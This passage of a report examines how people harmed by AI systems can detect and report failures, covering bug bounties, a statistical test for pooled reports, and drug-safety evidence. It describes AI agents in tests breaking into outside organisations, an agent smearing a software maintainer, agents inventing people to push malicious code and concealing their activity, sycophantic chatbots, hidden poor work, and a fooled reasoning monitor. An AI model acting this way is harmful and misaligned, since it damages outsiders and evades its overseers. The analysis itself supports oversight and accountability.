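A standard reporting form and legal protection would help outside experts most. The form makes a report easier to check, and the protection matters to someone who probes a system on purpose. A tenant rejected by a screening algorithm has probably not tested anything and may not know which company's model was involved. She would benefit indirectly if a researcher took up her case.

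Developers' current bounties are much narrower than this proposal. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March, alongside its existing programme for security flaws. The new bounty mainly covers AI agents, leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways around its account restrictions. An attack that hijacks someone's agent qualifies if it works at least half the time. Jailbreaks, which trick a model into breaking its rules, do not qualify, although OpenAI sometimes runs private contests on particular dangers such as biological weapons.

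The list mentions neither bias nor people who never used the product. OpenAI says it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to "user harm" and have a clear remedy. One category might reach further, because it covers any potentially harmful action by an OpenAI agent, as long as the report shows "plausible and material harm", and does not specify who must be harmed. A company whose servers an agent had entered could therefore argue that its report qualified. Someone whose job application a ChatGPT-based tool had marked down would have a much weaker case, because the employer chose how to use the model.

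Anthropic's public bounty excludes its models' outputs. Its May 2026 policy covers flaws in infrastructure and code, but not harmful content, jailbreaks or false statements. People can email these problems to a separate address, with enough detail for the company to reproduce them.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the policy in good faith, the kind of protection Kenway and Longpre both called for. But the company alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith. It also asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone else until it confirms in writing that they may.

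Google's programme, launched in October 2025, likewise excludes jailbreaks and problems with a model's alignment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report content problems through the product itself, which is awkward for someone who doesn't use it. Microsoft sets the rewards in its Copilot bounty by type of security vulnerability, such as manipulating the model's reasoning or extracting private information from it.

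There are practical reasons for these limits. Engineers can usually confirm a security flaw by repeating the steps in a report, and they know when they have fixed it. But whether a model treats a group unfairly may depend on thousands of answers and on what people consider fair. Companies also worry that a broad bounty would bring in more false reports than they could check. A separate channel for reports of unfair treatment could handle them more slowly, without paying for each one.

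Even a much broader bounty from a model's developer would miss many of the systems that harm non-users. Police forces, landlords and employers choose how to use these systems, and often combine them with their own data and procedures. These organizations would have to invite reports themselves and accept them from people who cannot reproduce a failure. Angela Lipps, for example, had no access to the face search that produced her name.

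## Turning scattered reports into evidence

Someone who cannot reproduce a failure may still be able to report it. A borrower, for instance, can say that a bank refused her a loan and give her age, sex, race and postcode. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that needs little more than this. The test identifies groups that file more than their share of the reports about a system. Under certain assumptions, this shows that the system harms those groups more often, without anyone having to verify individual reports.

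### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

The test compares two numbers for each group. One is *μ*₀, the group's share of the affected population, such as everyone who applied to the bank for a loan. The other is *μ*, its share of the reports. The administrator picks a factor *β* and asks whether

*μ* > *β* × *μ*₀

If a group makes up 20% of applicants and *β* is 1.5, the question is whether it files more than 30% of the reports. Groups can overlap, so a report from a young Black woman can count toward the totals for women, young people and young Black women.

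A group might file many reports because the system harms it more often, or because its members complain more readily. To separate these explanations, start with reports per head. A group with 20% of the people and 35% of the reports files 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75 times as many per head as the average. Reports per head equal harms per head multiplied by reports per harm, so

*μ* ÷ *μ*₀ = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

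The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Suppose the ratio in brackets is at most *b*. If the test then shows that *μ* is at least *β* × *μ*₀, it follows that

relative risk ≥ *β* ÷ *b*

With *β* = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so the system harms the group at least 40% more often than average.

A hypothetical bank has 10,000 applicants, wrongly refuses 1,000 of them, and is the subject of 500 reports. One group has 2,000 applicants, of whom the bank wrongly refuses 280, and files 175 reports. The group makes up 20% of applicants but files 35% of reports, so its share of reports is 1.75 times its share of applicants. It files 0.625 reports per wrongful refusal, which is 1.25 times the average of 0.5. Its rate of wrongful refusal is 14%, or 1.4 times the average of 10%. An administrator who knew only the reports and the mix of applicants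 could have calculated the 1.4 by dividing 1.75 by 1.25, provided she was right about the 1.25. Mistaken reports count too, so a group that often complains without cause also has a high ratio of reports to wrongful refusals.

Dai and colleagues derive a second result, for the group's rate of harm itself. Let *h* be how often harmed members of the group report, and *f* how often unharmed members report, both as multiples of the average for the whole population. Then, as long as *h* is larger than *f*,

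rate of harm ≥ (*β* − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

In the paper's example, *β* is 1.5, *h* is 2 and *f* is 1, so the system must harm at least half the group. But the answer depends heavily on *h*. If a system harms 1% of people and only they report, *h* is about 100 and *f* is 0, and the same *β* implies a rate of just 1.5%. The first result is usually more useful, because an administrator can guess how much groups differ in reporting more easily than how often harmed people report.

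### How many reports are enough

If four of the first ten reports come from a group that makes up 20% of the population, that could easily be luck. An ordinary significance test allows for luck, but it assumes that someone collects a fixed number of reports and tests them once. An administrator who repeats the test after every report risks a false alarm each time, and will eventually get one. A sequential test sets a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated testing.

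In the simpler of the researchers' two tests, the administrator counts the group's reports among the first *t* and flags the group if the count reaches

*βμ*₀*t* + *C* √(2.07 *t* ln(*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)² ÷ *α*))

Here *k* is the number of groups and *α* is the error level, the highest acceptable chance of ever flagging any group whose underlying share of reports is within the limit. Setting *C* to 1/2 keeps that chance at or below *α* however few or many reports arrive. The first term is the count expected from a group exactly at the limit. The second is an allowance for random variation, which grows more slowly than the number of reports.

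If a group makes up 20% of the population, and *β* = 1.5, *k* = 10 and *α* = 0.1, the threshold after 100 reports is 30 + 21.5 = 51.5. A group that had filed 40 of them would still be below it. If the group keeps filing 40% of reports, its expected count crosses the threshold near report 486, at 145.8 + 48.6 = 194.4. If it files only 35%, this happens near report 2,014. Halving the gap between the group's share of reports and the 30% limit roughly quadruples the number of reports needed.

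Testing 100 groups instead of ten moves the crossing point at 40% only from report 486 to about report 608. Small groups delay detection much more. A group with 2% of the population that files 4% of the reports is also overrepresented by a factor of two, but it would not cross the threshold until about report 53,600. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that when two groups are equally overrepresented, their tests find the larger one first. This follows from the arithmetic of the tests, whereas Twitter's bias bounty favoured large groups through its scoring rules.

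The second test works like a series of bets and usually needs fewer reports. Each group has an imaginary pot that starts at $1, and before each report arrives, the test bets that it will come from that group. With a limit of 30% and a stake of one half, a report from the group multiplies the pot by 1.35 and any other report multiplies it by 0.85. If the group's true share is 30%, the pot stays the same on average, because 0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1, so the chance of it ever reaching $100 is at most one in 100. With ten groups and an error level of 0.1, the administrator flags a group when its pot reaches $100. A group that files 40% of the reports would reach $100 after about 200 reports, less than half as many as in the simpler test. The real test adjusts its stake as reports come in, so it needs some extra reports.

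### Results from vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried their tests on reports to the US vaccine system about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and went through the reports in the order they arrived. With *β* = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. The simpler test needed 69 and 530 reports for the same groups. Even with *β* = 3, the betting test needed 80 and 302.

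The reports might have arrived in a lucky order, so the researchers also shuffled them 100 times. By the hundredth report, the betting test had flagged at least one group in about 80 of the shuffles, and the simpler test had done so in about 20.

Both groups really were at higher risk. In their later proposal for a standing reporting channel, Dai and colleagues recall that doctors first discussed myocarditis as a side effect in general, and that later analyses of the reports showed the risk was concentrated in younger men. Splitting the reports by group from the start could have shown this sooner.

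But the researchers chose myocarditis in advance, already knowing it was a side effect. They suggest that case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have led an administrator to look for it. In that case doctors would have discovered the side effect, and the test would have shown who was most at risk. An administrator could instead test for many side effects at once, since the extra allowance for chance findings is modest, but she would need a list of them. Medicine has standard names for symptoms, whereas people might describe the same fault in an AI system in dozens of different ways.

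The test also cannot detect a harm that falls equally on everyone, because no group's share of the reports would rise. Vaccine regulators usually deal with this by comparing reports of a symptom with its historical rate, but a new AI system has no historical rate.

The mortgage study is closer to the refused borrower's problem. In 2021 journalists at *The Markup* found large racial disparities in American lenders' decisions, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues used data on 183,000 applicants to three large lenders to examine whether reports could have revealed the disparities. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and tested 115 groups defined by combinations of race, sex and age.

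No real applicants had filed reports, so the researchers simulated reports in three ways. In the first, refused applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report. In the second, everyone who was refused reported. In the third, refused applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to report, which would make the reports a poor guide to unfair refusals. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test's first alarm, followed by the true relative risk of the group the test flagged.

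| Who reports | *β* = 1.2 | *β* = 1.4 | *β* = 1.6 | *β* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 638; 1.70 | 1,542; 1.77 | 4,157; 1.82 | 16,425; 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519; 1.65 | 1,073; 1.72 | 2,714; 1.75 | 9,977; 1.89 |
| Mostly those with poor finances | 403; 1.65 | 718; 1.68 | 1,688; 1.71 | 4,629; 1.76 |

On average, the flagged groups had suffered more unfair refusals, even when the wrong people did most of the reporting. The simpler test flagged similar groups but took about three times as long at *β* = 1.2. A looser version, whose guarantee is only approximate, needed fewer than 100 reports at that setting. But at *β* = 1.6, with mostly poor applicants reporting, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, meaning they had suffered almost no extra harm.

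The second row is the most encouraging for non-users. These applicants reported only that a lender had refused them, which they would almost certainly notice, and did not need to know whether the refusal was unfair. The same number of reports would be enough even if only one in a hundred refused applicants reported, as long as those who did were typical of the rest.

The test performed better on these data than the theory guarantees. In the third simulation, one group filed 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm. To be certain of a relative risk of 1.2, an administrator would have needed a *β* of 1.2 × 2.7 = 3.24, far above any value in the table. The test might not work as well on another lender's data.

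Pooled reports can also be useful without a formal test. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers and has helped them organise and influence legislation. The pooled figures were harder to dismiss than individual drivers' complaints.

### Knowing who could have been harmed

To run the test, an administrator needs to know each group's share of the affected population, but not the total number of people or decisions, which outsiders often lack. This makes the test easier than calculating how often a system fails.

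Even each group's share of the people a system affects can be hard to find. The US government publishes data on mortgage applicants, but the vaccine data gave people's age and sex separately. Dai and colleagues had to estimate the share in each combination of age and sex by multiplying the separate shares, which assumes that men made up the same fraction of vaccinated people at every age. For many AI systems, such as those landlords use to screen tenants, the public has no such figures.

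Comparing reports with the wrong population can produce a misleading alarm. Suppose Black residents make up 20% of a city but are the subject of 40% of its police face searches, and every search is equally likely to lead to a wrongful arrest. They would file about 40% of the reports, twice their share of the population, and would suffer more wrongful arrests per person than other residents. But the disparity would come from how often police searched for them, not from the software being less accurate for Black people.

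### Unequal reporting

The most doubtful assumption is that groups do not differ too much in how readily they report. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) measured such differences in 223,416 requests that New Yorkers made to the city's parks department about street trees. A neighbourhood may send few requests because its trees are healthy or because its residents rarely report problems, and the number of requests alone does not show which.

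The researchers solved this by looking at duplicates. Once someone has reported a fallen branch, the city knows the branch is there, and the speed at which other people report it shows how readily people in that area report. In the simplest version,

reports per day = later reports ÷ days between the first report and the inspection

Suppose inspectors took a combined 60 days to reach three fallen branches that had been reported, and people reported those branches six more times in the meantime. That is one report per branch every ten days, so a newly fallen branch in the area would go unreported for ten days on average.

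Liu and colleagues estimated these average delays for trees of similar size and condition:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a pavement or sewer | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others. Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster, even after the researchers allowed for the type and seriousness of the problem. Patients' demographic characteristics also affect how likely they are to report harm from their care, according to AHRQ's *The missing evidence* (2016), a US health agency's summary of a research review.

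A threefold difference in how likely groups are to report harm would badly distort the test. Suppose a lender's applicants fall into two groups of equal size, and the first is three times as likely as the second to report an unfair refusal. If the lender unfairly refuses both groups at the same rate, the first group will file 75% of the reports and look overrepresented by a factor of 1.5. If the lender unfairly refuses the second group three times as often, each group will file half the reports and the test will find no disparity.

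If reports about New York's trees are any guide, poorer groups are likely to report less, so the test will probably miss harm to disadvantaged people more often than it falsely flags it. When the test does flag a group that underreports, the evidence is stronger than it looks. If a group files only 0.8 times the average number of reports per harm and the test still flags it at *β* = 1.5, its relative risk is at least 1.5 ÷ 0.8, or nearly 1.9.

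Duplicate reports could help correct for unequal reporting of some AI failures. Several people might report the same driverless car blocking a road, or the same face scanner locking tenants out of a building. But Liu and colleagues say that their method does not easily handle private problems, such as bedbugs in a flat. A loan refusal is similarly private, since usually only one person receives the letter.

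### What patients' reports add to doctors'

Statistical methods are of little use unless ordinary people's reports contain something new, and the best evidence that they do comes from drug safety. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has collected health professionals' reports of suspected side effects since 1964 and opened to patients in October 2005. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from professionals over the next two years.

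Patients and professionals reported mostly different things. Only 10.6% of the drug-reaction combinations in the reports came from both groups. Patients' reports were about as likely as professionals' to include a reaction that the regulator classed as serious. They were also longer, with a median of 45 words against 15 for professionals, and more often described how the reaction had affected the person's life.

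The researchers then looked for statistical signals, meaning reactions reported disproportionately often with a particular drug. Combining the two sets of reports produced 508 signals that neither set had produced alone. Of these, 47 were for serious reactions that the drug's official product information did not list. But 186 signals from the professionals' reports disappeared in the combined data. This can happen when patients send many reports about a drug but seldom mention a reaction that doctors reported, because that reaction then makes up a smaller share of the total. *How do patients contribute to signal detection* also warns that combining the reports can lose information. An administrator can avoid this by analysing the two sets separately as well as together.

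A signal is only a reason to investigate, and Avery and colleagues did not show that all 47 drugs had caused the reported reactions. Assessors who examined a sample of the reports rated most of the links between drug and reaction as merely "possible", in patients' and professionals' reports alike.

The evidence on speed is mixed. *A patient-centred web-based adverse drug reaction reporting system* cites a 1996 study by Egberts and colleagues, which found that patients' reports can identify new reactions faster than doctors' reports. In the Yellow Card data, patients took a median of 104 days to report a reaction and professionals took 28, although researchers could not calculate the delay for more than 60% of patients' reports. Both findings could be true, because a patient may report a strange symptom before any doctor suspects the drug, even if most patients take longer to report.

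Few people report because few know that they can. In a 2009 survey of 2,028 British adults, 8.5% had heard of the Yellow Card scheme. *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia* gives a figure of 10.4% for Australian consumers. Almost half of the patients who used the Yellow Card scheme had learned of it from a pharmacy. This supports putting a link to a reporting form in a bank's refusal letters.

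This evidence applies only partly to AI, because patients know they took a drug and can feel many of its side effects.

### Harm that nobody notices

If members of a group never notice a harm, they don't report it, and *μ* is zero no matter how high their relative risk is. For example, the patients whom a hospital's risk score wrongly passed over for extra care never noticed the harm.

The test can even flag the group that the system harms less. Suppose a system harms group A twice as often as group B, and the two groups are the same size. People in A notice and report one harm in 20, while people in B notice and report one in two. For every 200 harms to A, which produce ten reports, there are 100 harms to B, which produce 50. Group B files 83% of the reports, so a test with *β* = 1.5 would eventually flag B.

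The administrator cannot discover this mistake from the reports alone. She would need outside evidence, such as a review of a random sample of decisions, including decisions about people who never complained. For the same reason, an absence of alarms is weak evidence that a system treats people equally.

### False and machine-written reports

The test's guarantee concerns only each group's share of the reports, so it does not protect against false reports. Dai and colleagues name "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a website with hostile reviews, as one danger. Language models make such floods easier, because one person can use them to produce thousands of differently worded reports. Careful reading may not reveal that these reports are false, and the test does not use their wording.

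Suppose the group with 20% of the population has filed 100 of the first 500 reports, which matches its share of the population. Under the simpler test with the same settings, someone who wanted to accuse the lender of discrimination could trigger an alarm by adding about 153 false reports in the group's name.

A company could also hide real discrimination by filing false reports attributed to people outside the group. If 40% of honest reports come from the group, adding one false report for every three honest ones lowers the group's share to 30%, the limit at which the test is designed not to flag it.

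False reports can make a harm harder to detect even if nobody is trying to influence the result. Suppose a prankster's software sends false reports under the name of every group, in proportion to each group's size. One false report for every three honest ones would reduce the affected group's share of reports from 40% to 35%, and the test would need about 2,014 reports instead of 486. If there were as many false reports as honest ones, the group's share would fall to 30% and the harm would probably stay hidden.

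Mild or mistaken reports from real people seem to be less of a problem than fabricated ones. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* found that consumers filled in their reports about as completely as physicians did. It leaves open whether a growing number of non-serious reports makes real signals harder to find, but it cites one study of European data from 2019 in which such reports did not reduce efficiency. That study was done before machine-written text became easy to produce, and people who report drug side effects are seldom trying to deceive anyone.

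An administrator could estimate how many reports are false by checking a random sample against the lender's records, if the lender cooperated. She could also require the reference number from the refusal letter and accept only one report per number. This would stop most floods of reports, but it would also exclude people who never received a letter, such as someone the police arrested without mentioning that they had used a face search.

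## Whether affected people can catch subtler failures

A man arrested after a facial recognition search can report the arrest even if the police never mention the search. Other failures give the harmed person less evidence, and more capable AI systems may produce more of them. An agent that breaks into a company's servers leaves records there, which the company can find if it looks. Someone whose delusion is slowly fed by a chatbot may enjoy the conversation, though his family may see that he has changed. If a lender's model refuses one group slightly too often, the problem shows up only in the totals. When an AI system does a job badly but produces something that looks finished, the people harmed may see no sign of a problem.

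### Break-ins that victims did and did not notice

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies were testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards against misuse switched off. So neither case involved a product in ordinary use, but the victims had not agreed to take part in any test.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had noticed the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. The company uses a language model to separate serious warning signs from routine noise in its security data. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days.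 They could tell that an AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but not which model it used or who was running it.

OpenAI (2026) named its own models on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to its August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Its monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

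The victim noticed the break-in first, although OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw them exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, on-call staff traced a security alert to the same kind of test and advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI also found in its investigation that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and it said it would notify the owners.

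OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April. It notified them on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three had noticed, and Anthropic says so in one passage. But the company was still trying to reach the third, so it may have known only that this organisation had not complained.

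The models had done things that a victim could have noticed. One copied users' data in bulk and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. The website hosting the package automatically removed it after about an hour, so an outsider's software caught part of the attack, but nobody traced it to Anthropic.

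In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first review had missed. It came across this case while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Greg Casar, a US congressman, had already complained that nothing in the company's answers to him suggested its own systems would have caught the first three break-ins. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the firm that built the tests had seen unusual network traffic before the review (Casar, 2026).

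Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records rather than through complaints, which makes them unusually good evidence on whether victims notice. At least two of the first three victims had noticed nothing for up to three months.

Three victims are too few to estimate how often victims notice a break-in, and these three may have been worse at noticing than most. The models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and an organisation with weak passwords may not monitor its servers closely. Hugging Face had a security team and computers that could run its own AI. If this explains the difference in detection, the organisations that are easiest to break into will also be the least likely to notice.

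Public databases did not help detect these break-ins. The OECD's monitor covers Anthropic's cases in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but only because the company had made them public.

### When an agent targets a person

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent looked into his past work and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. It then linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code, where he could hardly miss it. Shambaugh described the attack on his blog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The programmer Simon Willison shared the story with his readers on 12 February (Willison, 2026).

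Shambaugh could not find out who was running the agent, so he publicly asked its operator to contact him. The operator came forward anonymously after six days and claimed to have neither ordered the attack nor read the post before it appeared. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, the operator had told it only to "act more professional".

The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so, according to Shambaugh, "no one company had the full picture" of what the agent was doing. A developer that searched its own logs might have found only fragments. Shambaugh thinks it 75% likely that the agent acted on its own, 20% likely that the operator directed the attack, and 5% likely that a person was pretending to be an agent. The target reported the attack, whichever of these explanations is correct.

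Most people would find this harder than Shambaugh did. He knew what an AI agent's work looked like, had a blog, and belonged to a community that spread the story. His own posts are among the main sources for the AI Incident Database's entry on the attack, so he did not have to wait for a journalist to interview him. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that poor AI-generated submissions were mainly reaching the most popular projects, which have more people to deal with them. Volunteers on smaller projects feared they would be next.

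The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a later case. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual data traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour.

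AISI does not say whether the maintainer or the monitoring caught the problem first. The maintainer could judge that the code was dangerous without knowing that a government test had produced it. That judgment was enough to prevent the harm, but someone had to trace the agent to stop it from trying the same thing elsewhere. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

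### Conversations that harm people who enjoy them

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those required for release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial and released it.

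Users soon complained in public that the chatbot was sucking up to them (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). OpenAI spent two days monitoring how people used the update and what they said about it. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

Users exposed this failure, but their feedback had also helped to cause it. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The flattering model then did well with the people in the trial. A rating records whether someone liked a reply, and people often like flattery. Public complaints are much more useful for finding this sort of fault because they let people describe a pattern across many replies.

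Some OpenAI staff noticed the problem before the public did. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled it because a trial showed that users kept coming back.

The change was probably easier for users to notice because it was sudden. They could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used a few days earlier. If the model had grown more flattering in small steps over a year, they would have had no such comparison.

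Milder versions of the problem had appeared before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the *Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails in March 2025 from people having "incredible" conversations with ChatGPT. The senders wrote that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. The Decoder describes the emails as a warning sign that sounded like positive feedback. The senders were describing a possible harm, but they thought it was a benefit and would not have filled in a form for reporting problems.

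Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian, spent 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that could take down the internet. Zeff (2025) notes in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that Brooks had no history of mental illness. While he believed in the discovery, he had little reason to report the chatbot that had helped him make it.

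Relatives and friends do not share the delusion, and they know what the person was like before. Étienne Brisson, from Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 after someone close to him was hospitalized for delusions involving a chatbot. The group collects accounts of such experiences and supports those affected and their families. It can see similarities between cases that each family would otherwise attribute to one person's illness.

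Parents have also gone to court. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents then found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August. In its investigation, the *Times* identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam.

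These families had evidence that other non-users usually lack. A rejected borrower cannot see how the lender's model processed her application, but Adam's parents could read what ChatGPT had told their son. Although they found the conversations too late to help him, they could connect his death with a particular system. A transcript alone cannot prove that the system caused the death.

OpenAI had the same conversations in its logs, yet the *Times* concluded that the company "did not see the scale" of the disturbing ones. In October 2025, after the Raines had sued, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal intent or psychosis. Cases like the Raines' gave the company a strong reason to do so.

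Relatives are unlikely to detect weaker effects. If a chatbot makes thousands of people slightly more isolated or stubborn, their families see no sudden change that needs explaining. The families may also not know about the conversations, which a healthy adult has every right to keep private.

### Differences too small for one person to see

An unfair difference in treatment can harm many people without giving any of them good evidence of it. Suppose a lender ought to refuse 20% of the applicants in each of two groups, but its model refuses 22% of one group. If a million people from that group apply, the model refuses 220,000 of them, and 20,000 of these refusals are due to the bias. All 220,000 people get the same letter, and ten in eleven of them were correctly refused, so anyone who blames the bias for her own refusal will probably be wrong.

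Comparing notes with friends will not help her much. In a group of 50 applicants, the lender should refuse about 10 but would refuse about 11, a difference that chance could easily produce. Pooling reports from strangers is better in principle, but the number of reports needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks.

Capable general-purpose models could also treat people differently in ways nobody planned, because they can search for information about a person and take it into account. Shambaugh asks what would happen if an employer had ChatGPT review his next job application and it found the agent's post about him. He noticed the post at once, but if it later kept him from getting an interview, he would see only an ordinary rejection, and his report of the attack would leave out that harm.

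General-purpose models are easier to test than a bank's private credit model because outsiders can often use them. A researcher can submit thousands of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age, and compare the answers. This would show how the model behaves with the researcher's instructions, but an employer may give it different instructions and data. To find out how the employer's version treats applicants, someone would still need the employer's records or permission to run a test.

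### Work that looks finished

AI systems can also do a job badly in ways that aren't obvious. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that staff had noticed a model quietly doing poor work on some tasks, while its monitors had mostly missed it. People who know what good work looks like may recognise a poor attempt, but affected people often see only the result, or nothing at all.

A local council might use an AI agent to search old files for people whose benefits the council has underpaid. If the agent only skims the files, it might report 40 underpayments when a careful search would have found 400. The other 360 people would hear nothing and have no new reason to complain, and the council would receive a tidy list with a plausible total. If the 40 people on the list reported how the system treated them, their reports would be favourable.

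The council could find the fault by putting some files with known underpayments among the others and counting how many the agent identified, or by asking an experienced caseworker to redo a random sample. Welfare charities could suggest which mistakes to look for, because they know the kinds of claim that officials get wrong. But somebody would have to decide to run these checks before any victim had complained.

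### More outsiders or fewer traces

Affected people could become better at detecting failures as AI systems become more capable, because agents act on many things outside the developer's computers. A credit model produces a score inside a bank, whereas an agent may send messages, change files and open accounts, and each of these actions can reach someone who keeps independent records.

Those records can be more reliable than the developer's monitoring. Anthropic tested several monitors on its incidents, and one that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the malicious package case, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that as true. Hugging Face had no access to the attacking agents' reasoning and looked at what was happening to its servers, so an agent's mistaken account of its situation could not mislead it.

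Better AI can also help the people affected. Hugging Face could not have reconstructed the attack in hours without it. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Smaller organisations may have neither the computers nor the staff to do this, but they could hire a security firm that has both.

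The opposing argument is that capable systems may leave fewer signs that an outsider can recognise. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. According to a summary on Plushcap of a report by the security company Socket, an agent called Kai Gritun submitted 103 code changes to 95 open-source projects within two weeks of joining GitHub. It did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI, and several projects accepted its work. The summary mentions no harm from these changes, but a maintainer who received a harmful one would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent.

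Affected people can miss a failure even when the AI doesn't try to conceal it. Anthropic says its models never tried to hide evidence of what they had done, and victims still missed the break-ins. People would also miss a credit model that refuses slightly too many applicants, or an agent that skims files.

Both arguments can be right about different numbers. Suppose agents harm 1,000 outsiders in one year, 300 of whom notice. A few years later, agents harm 10,000 outsiders, 1,000 of whom notice. The number who notice has more than tripled, but the share has fallen from 30% to 10%, and the number who notice nothing has risen from 700 to 9,000. If everyone who noticed filed a report, someone who saw only the reports might think detection was improving.

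The evidence so far supports the optimistic argument when damage is sudden and hits organisations that watch their systems closely, and the pessimistic argument in nearly all other cases. To follow the trend, researchers would need cases found without the victims' help. Developers could supply some by searching their logs for harm to outsiders, asking each victim whether it had already noticed, and publishing the answers. Anthropic did much of this in July, and repeating it every year would show roughly whether victims were noticing a smaller share of the harm. It would still miss harms that do not appear in the logs.

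### What the proposed aids would change

Four proposals might help affected people detect more failures: telling them when AI is used, giving AI agents identifiers, pooling reports, and opening developers' logs to outsiders. They act on different filters in the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

| Aid | Filters it would widen most | Where it would help | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
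| Notice that AI was used | Attribution | Refusals and other decisions that people know about | Harms people don't perceive |
| Agent identifiers | Attribution and recording | Break-ins, harassment and unwanted messages | Agents with false identifiers or none |
| Pooled reports | Recording and capture | Problems that many people notice separately | Harms nobody reports |
| Access to logs | Detection and disclosure | Failures that no outsider has noticed | Effects the logs don't record |

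A notice can help a lot with attribution but little with detection. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 subtle harms led to an expected 0.45 database entries. If a notice allowed people to trace every harm they noticed, instead of one in ten, the expected number would rise to 4.5, but 900 harms would still go unnoticed. A notice would not have helped Brooks either, since he already knew he was talking to a chatbot.

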